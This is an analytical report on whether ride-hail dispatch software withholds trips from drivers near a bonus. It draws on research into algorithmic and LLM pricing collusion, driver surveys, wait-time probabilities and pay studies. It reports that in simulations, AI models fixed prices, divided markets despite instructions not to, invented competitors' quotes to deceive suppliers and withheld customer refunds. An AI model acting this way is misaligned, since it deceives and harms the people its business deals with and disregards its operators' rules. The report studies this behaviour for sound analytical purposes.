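Collusion between language models therefore depends a good deal on the sellers having similar goals and information. A short-sighted seller gains little from not undercutting its rivals today, and a seller cannot respond to a price cut it cannot see. A difference in model size alone barely mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices.

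Lee's study, from October 2026, varied the maker of the model instead. Four firms competed, each run by the cheapest model from Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. When all four firms used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Gemini firms captured 72%, DeepSeek firms 24% and GPT firms none. On average, markets with a mix of models were not significantly less collusive than markets where every firm used the same one, but the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive.

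These findings are consistent if the outcome depends on how the sellers behave rather than on whether they run the same software. Mixed markets that included Gemini tended to have higher profits than the uniform markets of the models they combined, because Gemini started with high prices and kept them high. Claude and DeepSeek priced a little below Gemini and earned more than it did.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared ways to prevent collusion. It repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. When the instructions stressed profit, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. Adding a warning to the instructions reduced prices but did not eliminate the problem. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive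 level, and adding another active seller lowered them further.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied language models that choose how much of several products to make and can collude by dividing the market among themselves. Without any rules, the models colluded severely in 50% of runs. Banning collusion in their instructions did not reliably reduce it, but a system that monitored the market and imposed penalties cut the figure to 5.6%.

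In both studies, changing what the software gained from collusion worked better than telling it not to collude. This should apply even more strongly to a dispatch optimizer, whose choices depend on a numerical score rather than on written company policies. A company rule against blocking would affect it only if engineers changed its objective, inputs or permitted choices.

### High prices by mistake

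An algorithm can also keep prices high because it has learned badly. Suppose two Q-learning algorithms have both settled on a price of 1.80. Each tried 1.60 a few times early on, when its rival was still pricing at random, and happened to earn little. Their estimates of the profit from 1.60 stay low, so neither algorithm tries it again, even though cutting the price would now raise its profit. The price looks collusive, but neither algorithm is using a strategy to support it.

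Lee cites studies by Abada and Lambin (2023) and by den Boer and colleagues (2022) which found that too little experimentation can produce seemingly collusive results. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that results also depend on the algorithm's design, especially whether it learns from what other prices would have earned. Calvano and colleagues also doubt that an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008) showed real collusion. In that experiment, algorithms held back output even when they had no memory and gave no weight to the future. Such algorithms cannot punish a rival, so they probably held back output by mistake.

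The forced price cut was partly a test for this kind of mistake. If the algorithms had merely overlooked a profitable cut, forcing one to make it should have raised that firm's profit, but it almost always lowered it. Calvano and colleagues also calculated the best possible reply to each algorithm's final strategy. In about half of the sessions, both algorithms were playing their best replies, and on average their profit was only 0.2% below what the best reply would have earned.

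Two further results support the same conclusion. The profit gain fell from 85% to 16% when the algorithms gave little weight to the future (δ = 0.35), and it was also small when they had no memory. More random experimentation tended to raise profits, up to a point, but it should have lowered them if the gain came from too little experimentation.

These tests are strong evidence that the algorithms in that market had learned a strategy. High prices in other markets could still be mistakes, as they seem to be in Lee's GPT markets. Prices there drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled, so the firms gained nothing from the high prices.

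Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm customers whatever process produces them. But the process affects how long the harm is likely to last. Calvano and colleagues note that firms would probably soon abandon software that optimizes badly, but would not have the same reason to abandon a profitable strategy. Similarly, if dispatch software neglected drivers close to a bonus because of faulty estimates, the company could lose money and would have its own reason to find the error. But if neglecting those drivers raised the score, the company's usual performance measures would show an improvement.

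### Simulated businesses that cheat suppliers and customers

Language models have also harmed outsiders while running whole businesses in simulation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench in which models operate vending machines for a year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and the models could email one another under pseudonyms.

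TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. The model wrote that price-fixing could break US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

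The refunds are the closest parallel to a driver's bonus, because in both cases the business owes someone money and paying it lowers the score. But these tests involved suppliers, customers and rivals, not workers.

The behavior was also partly prompted. Nobody told the models to lie or withhold refunds, but in a test of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions threatened them with shutdown if they earned too little, according to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's role in Anthropic's safety testing.

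Not all models given a profit goal behave this way. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. It did not lie about refunds or use control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, as some earlier Claude models had.

### From pricing to dispatch

Blocking bonuses should be easier to learn than collusion in one respect, because a platform doesn't need a rival's cooperation. In collusion, a high price is profitable only while the other firm also keeps its price high, and each algorithm has to learn this while the other is still changing. Mathematicians have proved that a single Q-learning algorithm in a stable environment will find the best policy under certain conditions. Calvano and colleagues note that there is no such general guarantee when several algorithms learn at once.

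A dispatch optimizer that chooses between drivers A and C is closer to the single learner. Drivers react by quitting or switching apps, but the decision to send C doesn't depend on what a competing algorithm does.

What the software learns about one driver also carries over to others. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, each pair of algorithms that learned to collude developed its own habits, so when the researchers switched the partners, the average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before recovering. Blocking a bonus doesn't depend on shared habits. If passing over one driver with 95 of 96 trips saves bonus money, passing over the next such driver probably will too, so a platform can pool its records across all of them.

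A short time horizon also affects collusion and blocking differently. Short-sighted algorithms mostly stopped colluding because they gave little weight to future punishment. But blocking looks more profitable when the horizon is too short to include the loss from drivers who quit. Shortening the horizon can therefore protect customers from collusion while making drivers worse off.

Delayed feedback makes blocking harder to learn. In the pricing experiments, the algorithm receives its profit at the end of each period, but a bonus payment can come days after the dispatch decision that affected it.

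Suppose that passing over A saves the platform an average of $10, but the software receives only the platform's total weekly profit from each driver, which varies for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of $200. To detect the $10 difference at two standard errors, the software would need records of about 3,200 drivers who got the trip and 3,200 similar drivers who didn't. If it receives bonus payments separately, and 90% of the drivers it passes over still earn the $100, it would need only about 36 of each. A large platform could collect either number of records, but the engineers' choice of what to record changes how many the software needs by a factor of almost 90.

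Calvano and colleagues found that noise weakened collusion without ending it. Random changes in demand lowered the profit gain from 85% to 80%, and larger changes lowered it to 70%. When a competitor entered and left the market at random, the gain fell below 60% and undercutting was often profitable. These results suggest that harmful strategies can emerge despite noise, but the algorithms got immediate feedback on the profit from each price, which makes their task much easier than learning about a weekly bonus.

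The pricing algorithms could also experiment freely, because their customers were simulated. In the main experiment, they tried every price in every situation about 20 times through random choice alone. A platform that assigned real trips that way would annoy passengers and waste drivers' time. With small experiments like DoorDash's, a policy might never pass over enough drivers near a bonus to learn that doing so is profitable.

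Engineers also decide what the software can observe. Calvano and colleagues gave each algorithm the rival's last price, which it needs to punish a price cut. Without memory of past prices, the algorithms earned little more than competitive profits. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, giving one seller less price data reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%. Similarly, a ride-hail algorithm needs data on drivers' bonus progress, or a proxy for it, to learn to keep them from earning bonuses.

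The pricing experiments make it plausible that a dispatch algorithm could learn to block bonuses if its objective, inputs and data allow it. But none of them tested a dispatch algorithm that could gain by keeping drivers from earning a bonus, so they cannot show whether blocking happens on real platforms, or how often.

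## Drivers say trips dry up near a bonus. Could chance explain it?

Since at least 2017, drivers have described something that looks like blocking. The long waits they report are real, but each driver sees only their own phone and cannot tell why no trips are arriving. The strength of this evidence depends on how researchers collected the reports and how often the same waits would happen if bonuses played no part in how the software assigned trips.

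### What drivers report

Dubal's 2023 law review article, *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, contains the most detailed testimony. Dubal, a law professor, spent more than eight years among Uber and Lyft drivers, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area. She went to their meetings and protests, joined their group texts and interviewed them.

A driver she calls Domingo told her that one night, at the end of a week, he had completed 95 of the 96 trips he needed for a $100 bonus, which he had budgeted for groceries. It was ten o'clock and he was in a popular area, but the last trip took 45 minutes to arrive. Domingo thought the software was passing him over for drivers who were further from their bonuses because it was "cheaper to give it to someone else," though he said there was "no way to verify that."

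Domingo did get his trip, so if the software held him back, it only delayed him. His theory describes the same calculation that would lead a profit-seeking optimizer to send driver C instead of driver A. But anyone who knows how the bonus works can see that incentive, so drivers could come up with the theory even if it were false. Another driver, Melissa, told Dubal that rides "start trickling in more slowly" near a bonus, and that this made sense for a company with more drivers than it needs.

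Dubal's note of the conversation with Domingo dates from May 20, 2020, early in the pandemic, but it doesn't give the date of the night Domingo described. If that night was also that spring, even a popular area might have had few passengers.

Drivers raised the same concern 28 times in Dubal's interviews and fieldnotes between 2020 and 2022, so the belief was common among the drivers she met. These mentions don't show how many drivers had a slowdown, because one driver could raise the subject more than once. Dubal also gives no count of drivers who reached their bonuses without trouble. Many of the drivers she met belonged to groups organizing for better pay, which probably attract people with a grievance. Dubal was studying how drivers experience and explain their pay, and she did not check the claim against trip records.

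By 2017, drivers already believed that they stopped getting trips as they neared a bonus. Mohlmann and Zalmanson (2017), in *Hands on the Wheel*, used interviews with Uber drivers and posts from driver forums to study how drivers cope with being managed by software. Solman (2017), in *How Uber drivers game the app and force surge pricing*, quotes the two researchers and a colleague as saying that drivers "believe they are not given rides when they near reaching a bonus." Uber introduced upfront fares in 2021, according to its *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025), so upfront pricing cannot have started the suspicion.

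PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising, two groups that campaign for workers, published the results of a June 2025 driver survey as *Uber's Inequality Machine*. One-third of the drivers said that in the past three months, rides had slowed down as they approached the number needed for a bonus or for the next level of Uber Pro, the company's rewards program. This wording combines two rewards, so the share who meant a bonus could be well below a third.

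The groups recruited 2,552 Uber drivers across the US through Facebook ads, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Respondents had to have driven at least 10 hours a week for the last three months and to answer questions whose answers a real driver would know. The questions help to keep out people who have never driven for Uber, but they don't correct for unhappy drivers having more reason to respond to an ad. A random sample of this size would measure the share to within about two percentage points, but this sample was not random, so the error could be much larger.

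Uber called the survey's method "vague" and its sample "unrepresentative," and said it did not adequately account for part-timers, who Uber says are the majority of its drivers. The objection about part-timers weakens the survey's income findings more than its bonus finding, because someone who drives a few hours a week will rarely get near a target of 60 or 96 trips. Frequent drivers are the right people to ask about bonuses. But Uber is right that the share found among these respondents, a third, can't be assumed to hold for all drivers.

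Food-delivery riders in the Philippines object to the height of a reward target that anyone can see in the app, rather than to hidden decisions about who gets the next order. Pulitzer Center's *When Apps Are Gamified, Workers Rarely Win* (2024) carries an investigation by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism, which interviewed dozens of workers. Riders for Grab, a large ride-hail and delivery company, need 480 rides in a month to reach the top reward level, or 16 a day without a day off. The riders say the number is hard to reach, especially outside the busiest cities, but none of those quoted says that bookings slow down as they get close.

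### What Uber has denied

Uber has answered part of the accusation. When a draft of Dubal's article appeared in 2023, Uber said "Quest promotion status" was among several factors that "are not considered in calculating fares," according to Business Insider's *Companies like Uber and Amazon use AI to pay people different wages* (2023). The others include race, ethnicity, acceptance rate, total earnings and prior trip history. Lyft did not respond.

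If the statement is accurate, Uber's pricing optimizer did not use bonus progress to set upfront fares. It also did not use total earnings or trip history, the most obvious proxies, which are on the same list. But the statement covers only what a trip pays, and Domingo complained about dispatch, meaning which driver got the trip.

In 2025 Uber told the San Francisco Public Press that "drivers aren't punished for turning down trips," and it disputed that the app slows down offers to drivers who decline low fares. This denial concerns dispatch, but only for drivers who refuse trips. The newspaper reports no reply from Uber to the finding about bonuses.

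Dubal quotes a study in which Uber's chief economist and co-authors state that neither the pay formula nor the dispatch algorithm depends on a driver's gender. A similar statement about bonus progress would answer the drivers directly. To cover learned blocking, it would also have to rule out proxies such as the number of trips a driver has completed that week.

Uber has said it wants to match trips more closely to individual drivers. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in February 2024 that the company could improve its "targeting of different trips to different drivers," using their preferences or "behavioral patterns." Software that chooses trips using a driver's past behavior has more of the inputs it would need to learn to block bonuses than software that uses only place and time. Khosrowshahi may have meant something harmless, though, such as sending airport trips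 to drivers who like them.

### A forged leak

A leaked company document could show deliberate blocking more directly than any driver's story. Something like this seemed to surface in January 2026. A Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer at an unnamed food-delivery company wrote that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and stopped showing well-paid orders to those who scored high. According to Fortune (2026), the post, which drew 86,000 upvotes, also described weekly meetings about how to squeeze more out of drivers.

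Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes how the journalist Casey Newton asked the user for proof and received a photo of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page technical paper full of charts and formulas. The paper fooled him at first. He then uploaded the photo to Google's Gemini, which can detect a hidden watermark in images it makes. Gemini identified the badge as mostly or entirely made by Google's AI. A former engineer at a ride-hail company also found mistakes in the paper. When Newton asked for a name, the user ended the conversation.

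Another news site, The Verge, received a badge that also appeared to be AI-generated, according to Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated*. Uber Eats and DoorDash denied the post's claims.

The post did not allege that anyone blocked bonuses, so the forgery is no evidence against that practice. But it shows that a document from an anonymous source is now weak evidence by itself. Newton points out that such a paper would once have seemed credible because it took so long to write, but software can now produce one in minutes. A leak about bonuses would need support from company records or from people whose jobs a reporter could confirm.

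The former engineer also told Newton that companies run experiments and describe the results in narrow documents, rather than writing down sinister plans. If so, real evidence of blocking would probably look more routine than the forgery. It might be a report on a new dispatch score, with a drop in bonus spending listed among the results.

### How long a wait can chance produce?

Suppose the software ignores bonus progress and the offer rate stays constant, so that a driver who has already waited 20 minutes is no more or less likely to get an offer in the next minute than one who has just started waiting. Waits then follow an exponential distribution. If the average wait is m minutes, the probability of waiting longer than t minutes is

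e^(−t/m)

If waits average 10 minutes, the chance of waiting more than 45 minutes is e^(−4.5), or 1.1%. If they average 17 minutes, the chance is 7%. The last column of the table is for a driver who tries for a bonus in 50 weeks of the year and looks only at the wait for the final trip each time.

| Average wait | Chance of waiting over 30 minutes | Chance of waiting over 45 minutes | Chance of at least one final wait over 45 minutes in 50 weeks |
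|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 5% | 1.1% | 43% |
| 17 minutes | 17% | 7% | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 30% | 17% | over 99% |

The result depends heavily on the average wait, which varies by city and hour. Gridwise's averages for pay per trip and per working hour imply one trip about every 39 minutes. If the pickup and the ride take 25 of those minutes, the average wait is 14 minutes and the chance of waiting more than 45 minutes is 4%. These are rough national figures, and Domingo's usual wait at ten at night could have been much shorter or longer.

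Assuming a constant rate also makes very long waits look rarer than they are. Suppose a driver's average wait is 5 minutes on busy nights and 15 on slow ones, and half of the waits fall on each kind of night. The overall average is still 10 minutes, but the chance of waiting more than 45 minutes rises from 1.1% to 2.5%, and nearly all of those waits come on slow nights.

If waits average 10 minutes, Domingo's was unlikely on that night. But if 10,000 drivers each wait for a final trip in the same week, about 110 will wait more than 45 minutes. Someone who spends years listening to drivers will probably hear from a few who waited that long.

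A story like Domingo's is still some evidence of blocking. Suppose blocking halves the offer rate and so raises the average wait from 10 minutes to 20. The chance of waiting more than 45 minutes then rises from 1.1% to 10.5%, so a wait like his is about 9.5 times as likely with blocking as without it. That ratio assumes Dubal picked the night at random. If Domingo instead described the worst of 50 such nights, the chance of at least one wait that long is 43% without blocking and almost 100% with it, and the ratio falls to about 2.3.

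Even the larger ratio would not identify the cause, because an ordinary slow evening with an average wait of 20 minutes produces 45-minute waits exactly as often as blocking that halves the offer rate does.

Chance could also explain why a third of drivers in the survey remember a slowdown near a bonus, even if no blocking occurred. A driver who chases a bonus every week for three months will have 65 waits near a bonus, counting the last five trips before each of the 13 bonuses. If the driver's average wait is 10 minutes, the probability that at least one of those waits lasts more than half an hour is 96%. Some drivers may have meant a repeated pattern rather than one long wait, but a survey that relies on memory cannot show how long anyone waited.

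Chance also produces near misses. A Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If a driver's weekly trips follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 96, about 4% of weeks end at exactly 95 trips, and almost 20% end between 91 and 95. In 50 weeks of work, the driver would finish one trip short of a 96-trip target about twice without any interference.

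Real drivers differ from this model in two ways that make it rarer to finish just short of a bonus. Their hours vary from week to week, which spreads out their totals. If the standard deviation is 20 trips instead of the Poisson value of about 10, only around 2% of weeks end at exactly 95 trips. Drivers also know their count, and one who has 95 trips and an hour left will usually keep working.

### Causes that cluster near a bonus

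Random waits fall anywhere in the week. Several ordinary causes could make them more frequent near a bonus, or easier to notice there.

The simplest explanation is memory. At an average wait of 10 minutes, a driver who makes 96 trips a week has about one wait of more than 45 minutes every week. If it comes after 95 trips, it may cost the driver a $100 bonus, and the driver will probably remember it and tell others, which is less likely if it comes after 40. The researchers whom Solman quotes found that drivers shared their theories about the software on a forum called UberPeople, where other drivers often echoed them. A driver who has read such a story will watch for long waits in the next bonus week. Tobias, a longtime driver in Dubal's study, told her that "a lot of it is just suspicion," because Uber knows so much about drivers and reveals so little about its decisions.

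The deadline can also make waits near a bonus longer. Drivers build up trips over several days, so they are usually closest to the target at the end of the period, which may fall in a quiet hour. If the average wait rises from 10 minutes to 20 late in the evening, a wait of more than 45 minutes becomes 9.5 times as likely, as in the blocking example. A driver who needs one more trip may also stay out later than usual, into hours normally too slow to be worth working. Comparing waits near a bonus with all other waits would therefore show a slowdown even if bonuses had no effect on how the software assigned trips.

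Crowding can have the same effect when many drivers' Quests end at the same time. Suppose one request arrives every minute and the software gives it to one of the idle drivers at random. With ten idle drivers, each waits 10 minutes on average. If seven more stay out to finish their bonuses, the average wait rises to 17 minutes, and the chance of waiting more than 45 minutes rises from 1.1% to 7%. Ridesharing Driver advises drivers to finish a Quest before the last day for this reason.

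The extra drivers make every driver nearby wait longer for trips, including those with no bonus to earn. In *Designing and Sequencing Incentives for Gig Economy Workers*, a study of a Thai food-delivery platform, Sinchaisri notes that bonuses for one group of delivery riders can change how long other riders wait. This is one reason platforms often test a bonus on a whole region at a time. A lasting rise in waiting would also produce more long final waits. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that Uber drivers in the UK spent more time waiting for jobs after dynamic pricing arrived.

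Drivers may also change which trips they accept. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Quests Are Changing* describes a veteran driver who finished trip-count Quests quickly by taking short and medium trips. A driver who turns down half of all offers to do this will wait twice as long for an acceptable one, even though offers arrive as often as before.

The opposite change is just as plausible. Sinchaisri points out that a bonus for completed orders gives drivers more reason to accept a poor one. A driver who accepts everything might drive a long way to a pickup, or finish in a quiet suburb where the next offer takes longer. Neither habit explains Domingo's night very well, since he called the 45 minutes "dead time" in a popular area. But either could explain some of the survey answers, because drivers who say that rides slowed down may mean completed trips rather than offers.

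### Targets at the edge of a driver's reach

A company can also cause near misses through the targets it sets. The Thai platform sorts riders into three tiers by recent activity and performance, then gives each tier its own targets and payouts. According to Sinchaisri, the tiers are intended to keep targets attainable for less active riders and meaningful for the most active. Meituan's software sets targets similarly.

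In the Poisson model, drivers are most likely to finish one trip short of a bonus when the target is close to their weekly average. Three drivers each need 96 trips, and the dispatch software treats them identically. The first averages 80 trips a week and finishes exactly one trip short in 1.1% of weeks. The second averages 120 and does so in 0.2%. The third averages 96 and does so in 4.1%, almost four times as often as the first. The third driver misses the bonus, by any margin, in about half of all weeks.

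If the company based the target on the third driver's past output, its choice of target caused many of those near misses. This is different from blocking, and an auditor who looked only at dispatch would miss it.

Drivers might still reasonably object to a target set at their usual output. It gives them a reason to work until the deadline every week, and in about half of those weeks the company gets the extra work without paying the bonus. If the company also raises the target after a good week, the driver's own effort makes the next bonus harder to earn. Grab riders in the Philippines told the investigators that in 2019 they could easily earn 800 pesos a day in incentives. Grab has since changed the scheme several times, and the same number of rides now earns them less. Some riders work 12 to 15 hours a day, and some described nodding off while riding. Grab says that it designs its incentives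 with workers' well-being in mind and that its app prompts drivers to take breaks after long hours.

A company can estimate how likely a particular driver is to reach a bonus target, while the driver has to guess from a few past weeks. The company could fairly answer that drivers see the target and the reward before they start, and that a bonus everyone earns without trying would buy no extra work. Still, telling drivers what share of people with similar records had reached the same target would remove much of the company's advantage.

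Personal targets also make blocking harder to detect from outside, because they produce near misses even without it. Only detailed trip records could separate any blocked bonuses from those near misses.

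## What have studies of ride-hail pay found?

Trip records could show whether requests slow down as drivers approach a bonus, and researchers have obtained records of millions of trips. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used them for this. A researcher would need each driver's bonus terms and progress, how long the driver waited for each offer, and which offers the driver declined. Studies of pay and dispatch usually lack at least one of these, but they do show how differently platforms already treat individual drivers.

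### Hourly pay in the UK

Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that helps drivers get copies of their own data under data protection law. The records they studied came from Uber's internal systems and covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber originally paid UK drivers by distance and time and kept a fixed percentage of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

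After adjusting for inflation, average pay dropped from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These hourly figures include all the time a driver was logged in and available, the definition of working time that a UK employment tribunal adopted. Uber prefers to count only the time spent on a trip or driving to a pickup. By that measure, pay dropped much less, from £37.01 to £35.91.

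Dividing one measure by the other suggests that drivers were busy for roughly 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. If they had stayed busy 60% of the time, they would have earned about £21.54 an hour in the second year. So about £2.50 of the £3.14 drop came from extra waiting, and the rest from lower pay while busy.

Dispatch and the number of drivers on the road both affect waiting. Drivers who met the researchers complained of a recent influx of drivers, which one estimated at 10,000. Binns and colleagues say their design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed.

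Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), the first of whom worked at Uber, show that drivers can wait longer between trips without any change in dispatch. After Uber raised fares, drivers worked more hours and passengers took fewer trips, so drivers spent a smaller share of their time carrying passengers. Hourly earnings returned to roughly their old level within about two months. The UK case is only partly similar because pay per busy hour did not rise there, but higher passenger prices could still have reduced demand.

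Lyft saw the opposite result after February 2024, when it guaranteed drivers a minimum share of what passengers pay and began showing them more about their earnings on each ride. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) studied 47 million rides and found that both pay and the share of time drivers spent carrying passengers rose. Drivers' average waits can therefore rise or fall after a change in pay, so they are a poor guide to what the dispatch software is doing.

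The UK averages also don't show the large differences between drivers. Among the 114 drivers with records for every month of both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, but their pay then diverged. Some divergence is inevitable when researchers sort drivers by how their pay changed, because a driver who happened to have a good second year is counted in the group that gained. But chance alone would not cause 93 of 114 drivers to earn less.

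The 258 drivers were volunteers from among about 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and people who join a scheme like Worker Info Exchange's may be more likely to have had problems with Uber. As a group, they were close in age and gender to UK private-hire drivers in general, though somewhat younger.

Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that Worker Info Exchange International has since sued Uber in Amsterdam over its pay and work allocation systems, on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. The claimants allege that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, a much larger claim than Binns and colleagues make.

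### The share that Uber keeps

Uber has said that its cut of UK fares remained stable at 25%, and the records partly support this. Its mean cut after dynamic pricing was still 25%, but the median rose to 29%. Uber kept more than half of the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

The mean take rate can also stay stable while Uber keeps a larger share of total fares, because the mean counts every trip equally, whatever the fare. Suppose Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare. The mean take rate is 25%, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues did find higher take rates on higher fares. The amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. They do not say whether they adjusted these figures for inflation, which was high in those years.

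Estimates for the US are higher and more disputed. Len Sherman, an adjunct professor at Columbia Business School, analyzed nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa who had completed about 50,000 trips in total. *Uber's Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (Business Insider, 2026) reports his finding that Uber kept no more than 20% of the fare about ten years ago and now keeps more than half in some cities. Pay began to fall behind fares in 2019, when Uber cut payouts, and fell further behind after upfront pricing arrived in 2022. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), a report by the workers' advocacy group NELP, cites a 2025 study that put Uber's share at 42%, up from 32% before upfront pricing.

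Uber says it kept an average of 21% of each fare in the third quarter of 2025. An Uber representative calls Sherman's take rates "wildly and historically misleading" in San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System*.

The figures may differ partly because they count Uber's share differently. Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers* (2026) describes a charge for commercial insurance and operating expenses that made up nearly 20% of a ride's cost. Uber attributes the charge to rising insurance costs. If a passenger pays $30 and the driver gets $15, Uber's take rate is 50%. If $6 goes to that charge and isn't counted as Uber's share, the rate is 30%. That is still well above 21%, so the charge alone would not explain the difference.

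The choice of drivers may explain some of the rest. Jalopnik reports that each of the three had driven for Uber in the same city for at least five years. With 50,000 trips, Sherman could measure their take rates precisely, but three long-serving drivers in two states are weak evidence about the average driver in the country.

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) came closest to studying blocking. In 2023 the researchers began designing an auditing tool with a labor union in Colorado. Its members told them about misleading bonus offers and suspected that platforms intentionally kept drivers from qualifying for bonuses. To investigate, the researchers would have needed drivers to take a screenshot of each offer they received before it expired, usually within 15 to 30 seconds. That was too much work for drivers, and potentially dangerous because they would often have been driving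 at the time.

The researchers and the union settled on the take rate, which was easier to measure. Their tool, FairFare, collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months, and organizers said it helped them influence a Colorado law on platform transparency. But the take rate cannot be used to detect blocking, because a lump sum for completing 60 trips does not belong to any one trip. A platform could keep an ordinary share of every fare while withholding the trip request that would earn the driver the bonus.

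### Pay that may depend on the driver

Under upfront pricing, a platform could offer two drivers different amounts for the same trip. When Uber extended the system to many US cities in 2022, its spokesperson told The Markup that the factors used to set pay included base fares, expected trip length and duration, demand at the destination and surge pricing (*Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities*, 2022). None of these factors is specific to the individual driver, but the list was not exhaustive, and the spokesperson did not explain how the algorithm calculates pay.

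In *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Kala, an economist at the University of California, Irvine, tests whether pay became more personalized after upfront pricing arrived. Kala uses staggered difference-in-differences, a method that compares groups that a change reaches at different times. Suppose average pay per trip falls from $12.00 to $11.00 where upfront pricing has arrived and from $12.00 to $11.70 where it hasn't. The second group suggests that pay would have fallen 30 cents anyway, so the estimated effect of upfront pricing is a 70-cent drop. The method works only if pay in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, but it still gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after comparison in the UK.

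In a 2026 abstract, Kala reports that algorithmic pay lowered drivers' average earnings per trip and made pay more personalized and more unequal. Earnings fell further for drivers who rejected fewer offers. Kala says this pattern is consistent with an algorithm that estimates each driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay they will accept, from their past decisions and offers less to drivers with lower estimates.

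Uber's denial contradicts that explanation, since it lists acceptance rate among the factors that do not affect fares. A simpler mechanism could produce the same pattern without personalized offers. Suppose every trip used to pay $12, and under the new system half pay $9 and half pay $13. The software makes the same offers to every driver, whatever their acceptance rate. A driver who accepts everything now averages $11 a trip, while one who rejects the $9 trips averages $13, so earnings per trip have fallen only for the driver who rejects less. The abstract does not discuss this alternative. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare what the software offered different drivers for similar trips, including the offers they turned down.

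The UK records also limit how much of the variation in pay could depend on who the driver is. Binns and colleagues trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. Models trained on 2022 trips predicted pay badly for 2023, after the pricing system changed. But a model trained on 2023 trips explained 89% of the variation in 2024, so most of the variation still comes from the trip. The unexplained 11% could still include sizeable differences between drivers. If pay per trip has a standard deviation of £10, the unexplained part has a standard deviation of more than £3.

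Kala also finds that algorithmic pay had benefits, shortening drivers' waits between trips and lowering passengers' fares. An earlier abstract by Kala, for a talk in the 2025–26 academic year, did not include these results. With shorter waits, a driver can earn less per trip without earning less per hour. For example, a driver who completes a $12 trip every 40 minutes makes $18 an hour, while one who completes an $11 trip every 36 minutes makes $18.33.

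Kala's findings appear to conflict with those of the UK study by Binns and colleagues. Kala finds the largest losses among drivers who reject the fewest offers, while in the UK study, drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept slightly more of them. The conflict may arise because Kala measures earnings per trip and the UK study measures earnings per hour. Drivers who accept nearly every offer may earn less on each trip but make up for it by waiting less.

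### Requests that depend on a driver's record

The best evidence that dispatch can favor some drivers comes from Chen, Luo and Yuan (2023), in *Driving the Drivers*. They studied a leading Asian ride-hail company, anonymized as Platform X. Its software typically chooses among drivers within three kilometers of a passenger, giving priority to those with higher scores.

A driver's score is the sum of points from the previous thirty days. Drivers earn points for the time they work, with more points for the hours the company wants to encourage. The app shows them the formula, their current score and their rank in the city. According to the app, a higher score brings higher priority.

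Chen and colleagues obtained records of every ride-hail trip completed in a city of about eleven million people in December 2018. The records included 40,104 Platform X drivers but not the scores, so the researchers sorted drivers by their schedules. They counted drivers as committed if they worked at least two consecutive hours in the encouraged periods on at least 8 of the month's 21 workdays. About 59% of drivers did.

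Committed drivers received 7.1% more orders per hour than other drivers working at the same time in the same districts. They spent 10.5% less time waiting, or about two minutes less per hour worked, and passengers canceled on them slightly less often. They earned about 8% more per hour. Platform X applies the same fare schedule to all drivers, so this gap comes from the trips they got rather than a higher rate of pay.

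The earnings gap hardly changed when the researchers compared drivers within the same one-kilometer squares, which suggests that committed drivers don't earn more simply because they know better places to wait. The researchers also concluded that more strategic cancellations, faster driving and better routes did not explain the gap. They did not have the drivers' scores, so they could not directly link a driver's priority to each extra order. Still, the company tells drivers that it gives priority to high scores, and the drivers who should have high scores wait less.

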